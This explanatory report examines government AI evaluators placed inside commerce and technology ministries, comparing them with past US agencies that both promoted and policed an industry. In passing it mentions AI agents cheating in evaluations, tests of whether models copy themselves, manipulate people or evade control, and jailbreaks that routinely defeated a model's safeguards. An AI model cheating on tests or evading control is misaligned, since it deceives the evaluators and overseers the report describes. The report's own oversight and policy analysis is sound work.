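# AI Safety Evaluators Inside Commerce, Industry and Technology Ministries

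## What government AI evaluators do and where they sit

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models and reports on what they can do and how they could cause harm. Most evaluators have no regulatory powers, so they cannot block a release or fine a company. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and about ten governments now have one. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models.

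Almost all of these governments put their evaluator in, or under, a department for commerce, industry or technology. Such departments exist largely to help businesses grow, and AI companies are among those they most want to see grow.

### How an evaluation works

Government evaluators usually have no legal right to access a model, so a pre-deployment evaluation, meaning a test before the model's public release, depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires it. The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, assessment after release and research. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on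 models still unreleased. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and since autumn 2026 has had a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI, but the older abbreviation is more familiar.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on voluntary agreements, and events in autumn 2026 showed how little they guarantee. According to press reports in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was over. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not promise that this access would last. With someone else's technology, he said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

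Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a commercial model refuses to write malware, the tester learns that its refusals work but very little about whether it could write the malware. The tester needs to measure that ability too, because anyone who gets past the refusals can use it. Testers measure separately how hard the refusals are to get past, and UK AISI treats safeguards as a research area of their own.

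The tests fall mostly into three areas: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, where a model acts outside the limits its developers or users set. The British and American programmes, the two largest, weight these differently. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists, under autonomy, whether systems can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them. It also lists influence on people's views and the resilience of society. The American mission, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the center to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control is not among the examples, but the wording does not exclude it, and the center's research blog has covered cheating in evaluations of AI agents. Unlike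 the British list, the American one includes assessing the systems of adversary countries for capability, security holes and foreign influence. The center has assessed GLM-5.2, for example, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Running a test takes judgement. The evaluator decides what to find out, picks benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and then works at elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model by improving the prompts, tools and settings. A reassuring result is meaningless if the elicitation was careless. In July 2026 the international network of evaluators completed its first guidance on these steps. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance also covers inference settings, scoring criteria and logs, so that two institutes testing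 the same model can compare results. Alongside it, the French evaluator advised institutes short of time and money to start with the decision the work will inform, run light tests first, and test in more depth only where a signal appears.

That advice is sensible, and it also shows how a ministry could influence an institute's work without changing any results. An institute that cannot test everything has to ask whose decisions its tests should serve, and a ministry worried about foreign competitors will answer differently from one worried about bioterrorism.

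Evaluators then share their findings with developers, other parts of government and, in part, the public. Developers can fix the weaknesses found, and CAISI describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". In the United States, CAISI shares findings with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that it convenes on national security concerns. Evaluators publish some findings in their own reports, and companies include some in the documents they release with a model. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6, for instance, lists vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

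Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some findings. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's intent and method while practising "selective disclosure", which means withholding chemical, biological and cyber test data and successful methods of breaking safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers or let test questions leak into future training data. But outsiders can't tell whether a finding was withheld for security or to spare a company or a minister. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing any of its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

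### Evaluating, setting standards and regulating

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does all three jobs for cars. It crash-tests cars with dummies in them, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes national vehicle standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, contrasts this with AI evaluation. An AI evaluator has the tools to test a model, but it needs the developer's permission to get access and cannot order the model withdrawn.

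Evaluating means measuring what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network and how often it succeeds. Setting standards means writing down how people should build, measure or secure such systems. NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, which are technical rules drafted with industry that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract adopts them. Evaluators also do some of this work, and guidance from their network builds on a NIST document. Regulating means using legal power to compel compliance through licences, bans, fines or orders.

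The three jobs can be done within one department and still have little influence on each other. In 2026 the Commerce Department regulated two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, by imposing export controls on them. CAISI, which is part of the department, had apparently tested the technology only days before. According to Transformer, its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No federal office or AI company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but its work informs regulation by other British bodies.

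An evaluator's influence therefore comes mainly from informing others. It has little influence if someone else decides what it examines and what it may publish.

### Parent ministries and combined mandates

A parent ministry is the department that appoints an evaluator's head, sets its budget and clears its publications. CAISI's parent ministry is the Commerce Department, with NIST between them. The head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since the last permanent director resigned.

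The ministry that houses an evaluator may not control it. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator housed in Commerce can therefore face pressure unrelated to Commerce's mission, and anyone who blames the ministry for pressure on an evaluator has to show that the ministry applied it.

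A combined mandate is a duty to promote an industry together with a duty to guard against its dangers. It comes in two forms.

In one arrangement, a single body both tests AI for safety and promotes the industry. Its director weighs these duties against each other, probably in private, and outsiders see only the result. CAISI's mission largely fits this description, since it includes biosecurity tests and also makes CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI's duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping secure American dominance of international standards. The current mission text uses "SI", for super intelligence, throughout because it is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

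In the other form, the safety body is responsible only for safety, and the ministry above it is responsible for promoting growth. Britain's institute worked this way under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute studied the risks of advanced AI. According to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, the department designated AI Growth Zones for data centres and oversaw the creation of a state fund that invests in British AI companies. To impose its wishes on the safety body, the ministry has to act, for example by cutting its budget, replacing its director or withholding a report. Such acts tend to leave traces, which makes this form easier to study, although there are no traces when an institute anticipates its minister's wishes.

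CAISI has both forms because it is under the Commerce Department, whose stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities." According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department for that reason.

None of this proves that the two duties conflict, and ministries often argue that they support each other. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the institute's work as a way to raise public confidence in AI, which would increase its use and so economic growth. That can be true of most tests, but not when a finding would delay or discredit a product the ministry wants on the market.

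### From Bletchley to ten evaluators

The pattern goes back to the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted someone other than the developers to test AI systems, saying that companies could not "mark their own homework". Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* dates both the British and American institutes to the summit. The British one grew out of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce, and the American one started as part of NIST. Japan set up the next institute in February 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traces its origin to Bletchley and to the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 international agreement on principles and a code of conduct for AI developers.

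Governments seem to have placed AI safety evaluators in economic departments more for convenience than because of any theory about who should oversee AI. No established regulator for frontier models existed, and the plan was to work with companies by consent, so governments turned to offices that already had computer scientists and industry contacts. NIST already specialized in measurement. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave a similar rationale. In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), it promised to contribute the knowledge and networks it had built up through two bodies, one of which, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), became the institute's host. The choice of department also determined who would control the budget.

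In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

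The table lists the parent as of autumn 2026 for the United States, Britain and Japan. For the other seven, it lists the parent and legal basis at founding, except that South Korea's law came later.

| Jurisdiction | Name | Founded | Parent | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No statute as of July 2026; a House bill would provide one |
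| Britain | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office since July 2026, DSIT before | Administrative |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | IPA, an agency affiliated with METI | Administrative |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Administrative |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Administrative |
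| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Administrative, with no legal personality of its own |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority; host is Nanyang Technological University | Administrative |
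| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science and ICT ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry | Administrative |
| European Union | European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission's directorate for digital policy | Commission decision; the AI Act adds regulatory powers |

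Few of these bodies have their own statute. A government that sets up an institute by announcement can rename, redirect or move it the same way. In the United States, H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that a House committee had unanimously approved the bill by July 2026.

A government can quickly move its AI evaluator to another department, as Britain did in July 2026. On 22 July, two days after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. Much of DSIT's science and innovation work went to the business department, but the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. The institute still works close to the growth agenda. Responsibility for AI strategy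 moved to the Cabinet Office at the same time, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government has the job of unlocking AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

Japan's arrangement is too complicated to show in a single table cell. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024), IPA hosts the institute and supplies its secretariat, while a council of ministries with its own secretariat in the Cabinet Office considers government policy for it. METI's launch notice named nine government ministries and offices, including the defence ministry and the national police. IPA has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, dropping the word "promotion", but it is still affiliated with METI.

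The case studies are meant to show whether the parent ministry's mission changes what an evaluator examines and publishes. An evaluator under a ministry that promotes growth might not examine certain risks, might test foreign models harder than domestic ones, or might withhold results that would hurt a national champion. It might also do none of these things. If it does any of them, the cause could instead be the president's office, the security agencies, a company's refusal to share a model, or a budget too small for the work.

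## Agencies that promoted and policed the same industry

Worries about combined mandates are much older than AI. At least three times, American politicians decided that one agency could not both promote an industry and protect the public from it, and they broke up the agency or rewrote its duties. As regulators of reactors, airliners and oil rigs, these agencies had legal powers that most AI evaluators lack. They are still the best-documented cases of combined mandates, though scholars disagree about what went wrong.

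### Three American precedents

The Atomic Energy Commission oversaw the American nuclear energy programme for 28 years. It both promoted nuclear power and licensed the reactors. This dual role ended after years of criticism, not because of a single accident. Carrigan's 2012 dissertation on regulators with several duties, *Structured to Fail?* (published as a book in 2017), describes mounting complaints through the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one.

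Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission while reorganizing energy policy. A congressional committee reported that the reorganization bill was meant to bring together energy research scattered across the government and to improve the regulation of nuclear power. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which President Ford signed that October, Congress found it in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation from the commission's other functions. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw reactors, and a separate research administration, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development.

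In 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost its duty to promote civil aviation but kept its structure. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 had required the agency to do this as well as regulate for safety, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* After ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing everyone aboard, critics attacked the dual mandate. Later that year Congress passed an aviation act with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". According to Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, the change made the FAA responsible only for promoting safety.

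However, the U.S. Code (2011) still listed "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" among the aims of aviation policy. Those aims guide the Secretary of Transportation, whose department contains the FAA, in the economic regulation of airlines. Congress had moved from a single body with two duties to a safety body inside a department that also promotes the industry, much like the British AI institute under DSIT.

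Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 by order, without a founding statute. The agency leased offshore tracts to oil companies under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, regulated the drilling, and collected the government's revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and several million barrels of oil escaped. About a month later Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency divided, saying its missions conflicted (Interior Department, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). By October 2011 three separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue. Snow (2010) reported in *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring* that the leasing and safety bureaus would answer to the same assistant secretary.

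The separation of leasing from safety lasted less than fifteen years. In July 2026, the Interior Department merged the two bureaus again with the order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, citing duplicate management and computer systems, the burden of coordinating, and the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The department kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, and attributed the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies. It gave no figures on accidents before and after the split, so the order is weak evidence on whether separation had made drilling safer.

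### When one goal is easier to count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard account of this problem in 1991. In their model, a boss pays an employee to do several tasks but can measure the results of some better than others.

Suppose an official at a drilling regulator processes permits and looks for hazards. His boss can count permits but not accidents that never happened. The official is content to work 40 hours a week and finds both tasks equally tiring. The first hour past 40 is a burden of 1 unit to him, the second 2, and so on. To the public, each of the first 20 hours on either task is worth 10 units, and each later hour is worth 2.

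On a flat salary, the official works 40 hours and has no reason to object if the boss asks for 20 on permits and 20 on looking for hazards. The public gets 400 units of value. Now the boss adds a bonus of 10 units for each hour's worth of permits. The official works 50 hours, stopping when the bonus for another hour isn't worth the effort. He spends all 50 on permits, because looking for hazards earns no bonus. Permit output is two and a half times what it was, but the public gets only 260 units, 200 from the first 20 hours and 60 from the other 30.

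A far smaller bonus would have emptied the hazard desk too, since any payment tips the choice between two equally tiring tasks. Nor can the boss fix the problem with a matching bonus for hazards. For a single task, the model's best bonus rate is

b = V / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where V is the value of an extra unit of effort, r is the employee's dislike of risk, c is how fast the burden of effort rises, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. With V at 10 and r and c both at 1, a perfect measure gives a bonus of 10 and a noise of 4 gives a bonus of 2. If the measure is nearly all noise, the best bonus is close to zero, because the employee would be gambling on luck.

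The boss can go back to a flat salary, or she can give permits and hazards to different people and pay only the permit clerk by results. The economic argument for splitting agencies is based on the second option. But the same theory supports keeping tasks together when doing one makes the other easier, so it isn't enough to decide which agencies to split.

Civil servants compete for promotions, budgets and praise, though they rarely earn bonuses per permit. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organize regulators, gives the example of the American workplace safety agency, which traditionally spent much more time on rules about accidents than on rules about long-term illness because accidents are easier to identify. The legal scholar Eric Biber made the general case in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). In a passage quoted in Government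 Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), he predicted that agencies will consistently fall short on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because success on the hard-to-measure goals earns few rewards.

Oil spills were at historically low levels until the offshore agency's last year. As Carrigan points out, such a record is weak evidence of safety in an industry whose accidents are rare and enormous.

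### Jobs, budgets and clearance

A government can change an agency's priorities without changing its legal duties. When President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, the number of job discrimination lawsuits it filed fell almost at once. Carrigan and Poole note that the number rose just as abruptly when he left.

The pressure on the Minerals Management Service to favor leasing over regulation came largely from Congress and successive presidents. Carrigan found that agency officials testified at more than 20 hearings where regulation was a main subject in the agency's first 13 years, but at only one in the next 15. Until the mid-1990s the leasing budget had lost $29 million relative to the regulatory budget, but between 1996 and 2009 it grew by almost $5 million more than the regulatory budget did. In 2006 Congress directed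 the agency to try to lease almost six million acres within a year. Carrigan doesn't claim to know whether the agency neglected safety, but he finds it hard to see how it could have chosen a different balance under those instructions.

Control over findings matters most for an evaluator. After the spill, some current and former scientists at the agency told reporters anonymously that managers routinely overruled studies pointing to environmental risks. One said that staff were "not allowed to conclude that the drilling will have an impact." Anonymous claims made during a scandal need some discounting, but these describe how managers could suppress a safety finding without changing the agency's budget, leadership or published mission.

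### Depending on the industry's cooperation

A regulator often knows less about the technology than the companies it regulates. In the mid-1990s the large oil companies moved into deep water, where safe drilling methods were still being developed, while smaller, inexperienced firms bought into the Gulf. The agency, whose budget was falling, concentrated its inspections on the newcomers and wrote deep-water standards jointly with the large companies.

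Talks with the industry about safety management systems began in 1991 and led to recommended practices from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. Companies did not have to follow them until after the agency's breakup in 2010. In the 1990s the agency won a government award for its efforts to "become customer focused", so its superiors evidently approved of this approach.

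People who call this capture, meaning that a regulator has come to serve the companies it regulates, sometimes get the mechanism wrong. Critics said the agency went easy on oil companies because it depended on their fees, but the fees it could keep came from leases that were not yet producing oil. If anything, it had a financial reason to delay production. Carrigan and Poole report little systematic evidence that industry fees make regulators lenient, and they advise checking exactly how the money affects each budget.

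### Whether separation helps

Carrigan ran the largest statistical test, using scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He assigned 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and compared how well the agencies met their goals on a scale from 0 to 100. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored almost 10 points lower than the rest (roughly a fifth of an average combined agency's score), after he controlled for funding and either the agency's politics or its parent department. According to a Cato Institute review of his 2017 book, combined agencies' raw scores were 32% below those of agencies that only regulate and 17% below those of agencies that don't regulate.

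This supports the critics of combined mandates, but not their usual explanation, that promotion crowds out safety. If it did, combined agencies should do badly at regulating and well at everything else. They were about equally mediocre at both, scoring 49.0 on regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others.

Carrigan also used federal employee surveys with more than 400,000 responses to test whether confusion about goals explained the gap. Staff in combined agencies were more confused, but accounting for this removed only 14% of the gap. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), attributes much of the trouble to agencies having to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms, such as helping a company under one programme and restraining it under another.

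The scores are open to doubt because the budget office belonged to a conservative administration and agencies with more conservative leanings scored better. A difference in outlook about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments went with an 11-point difference in score, more than the penalty for combining missions. The analysis also compares different agencies over the same period and doesn't follow any agency through a break-up, so it can't show that dividing one would close the gap.

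Separation can be expensive, as the arrangement before the Minerals Management Service suggests. Until 1982, two Interior agencies shared the work. The Bureau of Land Management handled it before a lease, and the Geological Survey managed the lease afterwards. They duplicated each other's work and fought over territory, and investigators blamed their poor coordination for the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue. Watt created the single agency to fix this, and the 2010 reform restored some of the division he had removed.

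The agency had also tried separating functions internally. Its revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the offshore staff on the Gulf, and the two groups had different skills and poorly connected computers. This protected each group from the other's priorities, which is why Carrigan doubts the popular theory that tax collection undermined safety. The conflict between leasing and safety is a more plausible cause, because those staff worked closely together. But the separation also hindered auditing, since the offshore staff often failed to send revised production reports to the auditors who needed them.

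In *Clarity or collaboration* (2018), Carrigan modeled this trade-off formally. An agency with two missions is unsure how much the politicians who oversee it care about each, so it hedges by dividing its resources more evenly than they would like. But it also knows the field and can move people between missions when conditions change, which two separate agencies can't easily do. Combining the missions can therefore be better when the work needs close coordination, especially if politicians want both missions to succeed.

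Instead of splitting promotion and policing into separate agencies, a government can leave them together and give another agency a say. Carrigan and Poole credit the idea to J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, who wrote in 2005 about agencies that lobby other agencies. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency whose plans might harm a protected species has to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which gives an opinion on the likely damage. The first agency keeps its mission but has to hear from an agency responsible for the goal it would otherwise neglect.

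### How far the comparison with AI evaluators goes

The precedents fit the European AI Office best, because it is also a regulator. Most other evaluators cannot issue permits, so companies have less to gain by winning them over. A company can still benefit from getting a reassuring report or avoiding a damaging one.

Carrigan's statistics may not carry over either. The penalty he found applied to regulators. Among agencies that combined other kinds of work, such as grants, loans or research, he found no significant penalty in five of six categories. The exception was services federal employees provide directly, where the penalty was 11 points. An evaluator that runs tests and does research could arguably belong in the direct services category or in one of the other five.

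When the United States split its nuclear regulator in 1975, the power to license reactors went to a new commission, and utilities had to deal with it. Moving an AI evaluator would transfer staff, computers and a set of voluntary agreements, but developers could decline to renew those agreements with the new owner. An evaluator's failures are also harder to see. A crash or a spill prompted two of the three American reforms, while a test that was never run produces no such visible event.

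AI evaluators face almost the same measurement problem. A ministry can count agreements signed and evaluations completed, but not the disasters that a careful test prevented, and a difficult investigation into loss of control adds no more to the total than a routine one. Dependence on the industry is worse for AI evaluators than it was for the offshore agency, because most of them have little to bargain with. Oil companies needed leases and approvals from the government, which gave the regulator leverage even when it relied on their expertise.

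Superiors control jobs, money and clearance in much the same way, but the pressure on an agency may come from outside its department. In the offshore case, the pressure to drill came mainly from Congress and the White House, and Salazar's reform left the new bureaus exposed to both. Critics who want CAISI out of the Commerce Department face the same difficulty, because the White House removed its director.

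A department that promotes an industry doesn't always silence its testers. Around 1900, Harvey Wiley was chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, which existed largely to serve farming. He produced evidence that additives in food and medicine were harmful and used it to build a public movement. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, and his bureau eventually became the Food and Drug Administration. Wiley's influence depended on the public learning of his findings, but CAISI can no longer publish its model assessments.

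## The US evaluator inside NIST, a voluntary-standards agency

NIST is a measurement laboratory that Congress built to be useful to industry. Founded in 1901, it was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, when Congress renamed it and rewrote its purposes in the Technology Competitiveness Act. Under section 271 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, NIST was to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while remaining the national measurement laboratory. Congress listed seven findings to justify this, of which six are about manufacturing, technology and industry. The other mentions public safety, along with scientific progress and product compatibility. Safety is therefore part of NIST's mission, but as one of several things that good measurement supports.

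*Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), section 272 in the U.S. Code, lists 13 functions for NIST. The first is to assist industry, partly by speeding up the sale of products based on new science. NIST can also maintain measurement standards, develop ways to test materials and systems, and advise government and companies. The section gives it no power to license, fine or ban anything.

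Congress gave these functions to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" NIST's director, so the authority NIST uses legally belongs to the secretary. NIST "may" publish data from its work when they matter to industry or the general public, but it doesn't have to, so a secretary can keep an AI evaluation private without breaking NIST's founding law.

In cybersecurity, Congress went further to reassure companies. NIST develops voluntary guidance for the owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids, but it may not require them to use particular products or designs. Federal, state and local agencies may not regulate anyone using information that a company gives NIST for this work, so a power company can describe its weaknesses to NIST without giving evidence to a regulator. The AI section that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2021 also forbids NIST to require particular products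 in its risk framework, but it has no matching protection for what AI companies disclose.

### How NIST writes a voluntary standard

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is an example of NIST's usual method. It is guidance, with no pass mark, but NIST wrote it in much the same way as its technical standards. Congress ordered the framework in the 2021 law, gave NIST two years to produce it, and required it to be voluntary. NIST had to define terms such as safety, bias and explainability, and identify ways to assess AI systems and reduce their risks.

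NIST started work on the framework by asking the public for information and holding a workshop in October 2021. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), it published a concept paper that December, a first draft in March 2022 and a second draft in August. At each stage, companies, universities and campaign groups could object to more specific proposals. By the time NIST released the final version on 26 January 2023, it had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations.

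NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes this process as "consensus-driven", but NIST considered the comments and decided what to write without a vote. In a private standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), members vote on the text. NIST's process favors organizations that can pay people to read drafts and write comments, which is easier for large companies than for small charities.

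It also favours content that many organizations can accept. The framework has four functions. A company sets up policies and assigns responsibility (govern), works out where and how it uses AI (map), assesses the risks (measure) and decides what to do about them (manage). NIST deliberately let each organization decide how much risk is acceptable. A bank, a hospital and an AI developer can agree on a process much more easily than on a limit, but someone testing a model for help with bioweapons eventually needs a limit.

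Adoption is the last step, and NIST can't require it. On the day it released the framework, NIST published statements from organizations that had promised to use or promote it. The founder of the AI company Moveworks later told a House hearing that his firm followed many of NIST's recommendations, according to News From The States. Such testimony shows that companies find the framework acceptable, but not that it has made their systems safer.

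Legislators and courts can give a voluntary document legal weight. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how American states have done this with the NIST framework and similar standards. Texas gives companies that follow one a defence against state enforcement action. California requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they use national and international standards. Colorado originally required companies using AI systems to adopt a risk programme in line with a recognized framework, but a state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards. Courts can also treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care even when no statute mentions them. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Ted Lieu's bill *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) would make the NIST framework mandatory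 for those agencies.

Andrew Burt, a lawyer who advised companies on AI, told AIwire (2023) that the framework's voluntary status was part of its advantage. He also expected it to set the standard. Both can be true, since companies help write a document because it doesn't bind them, and their involvement can then lead a legislature or judge to adopt it.

### The institute's first year

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the department acted at Biden's direction, so the White House was involved in the evaluator's work from the beginning. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing and security, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content,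 and give researchers places to run tests.

The day after the announcement, NIST (2023) invited organizations to join a consortium that it called a core element of the institute. A year later the consortium had about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. NIST was using its usual method of gathering interested parties and asking them to help develop guidance.

The leadership was more mixed. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as director and Elham Tabassi, who had coordinated the risk framework, as chief technology officer. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under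 human control. Its anonymous sources feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on catastrophic risks from AI, would damage NIST's objectivity. They also said the choice had come from Raimondo. She announced his appointment as head of AI safety in April.

The sources were anonymous, so it's hard to know how many people objected or how strongly. If the story is right, though, it goes against the usual worry about parent ministries. In this account, a Commerce secretary pushed the evaluator towards catastrophic risk, and measurement staff resisted because they thought this would make it look partisan. A ministry's influence depends on what its minister wants as well as on its mission.

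In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, do joint research on risks and how to reduce them, and work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

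NIST also uses a more formal contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, and required one from members of its AI consortium. Federal law bars the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that a company brings to work under such an agreement, so a developer can keep its training methods secret indefinitely. The agency may also agree to withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets or confidential had the company produced them alone. Protection for test scores is less clear, because the government may have produced them, and their release could depend on what the two sides agreed.

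NIST's announcement of the 2024 memoranda didn't include their text or explain what the companies could keep confidential, so outsiders had to judge the arrangement by what the institute published.

### The first joint test

On 19 November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint results, from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), they had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried preliminary versions on a small set of tasks, fixed faults in the setup that made the model seem weaker than it was, and then ran the full set. They compared the results with those of three models already available, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

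The table gives the main results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Scores in brackets are for the best comparison model.

| Area | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Well below human experts on most research questions; sometimes above them with specialist software | Not published |
| Cyber attacks | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks (29%), from a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
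| Software and AI development | Average score of 57% on improving machine-learning models (48%) | 66% on software engineering (64%) and 47% on general reasoning (35%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

Some of these differences mean very little. On the American cyber tests, the scores of 32.5% and 35% represent 13 and 14 challenges out of 40, and the standard error, calculated with the institutes' formula, is about 7 percentage points.

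The institutes published the finding on safeguards even though it was the most awkward one for Anthropic. They softened it by adding that it was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also named most of the question sets, explained how they built the testing software, and warned that users with more time would probably find better ways to get past the safeguards. This is decent evidence that an evaluator inside a commerce department could publish something unflattering about a company whose goodwill it relied on. The evidence would be stronger if the finding had been surprising or had threatened to delay the product.

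Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the public got them four weeks after the release. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was safe or suitable for release. That was honest, since they had tested only a few abilities for a limited time, but it meant readers could not tell from the results whether Anthropic should have released the model. In December the institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, cyber attacks and software development but not safeguards.

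### Slow standards and fast models

NIST published the risk framework just over two years after the law that ordered it, while the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four months after the version it replaced. When NIST released the first draft in 2022, Tabassi said the agency knew "full well how quickly AI technologies are being developed." OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, after the second draft and two months before the final version. NIST then had to write a separate supplement on generative AI.

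NIST wrote the supplement much faster because a presidential order set deadlines. According to the Federal Register (2024), it asked for comments in December 2023 and had published drafts of the supplement and three other AI documents by early May. So the process doesn't have to take two years, although a faster one gives smaller organizations less time to respond. NIST expects to revise the main framework only after people have used it for several years.

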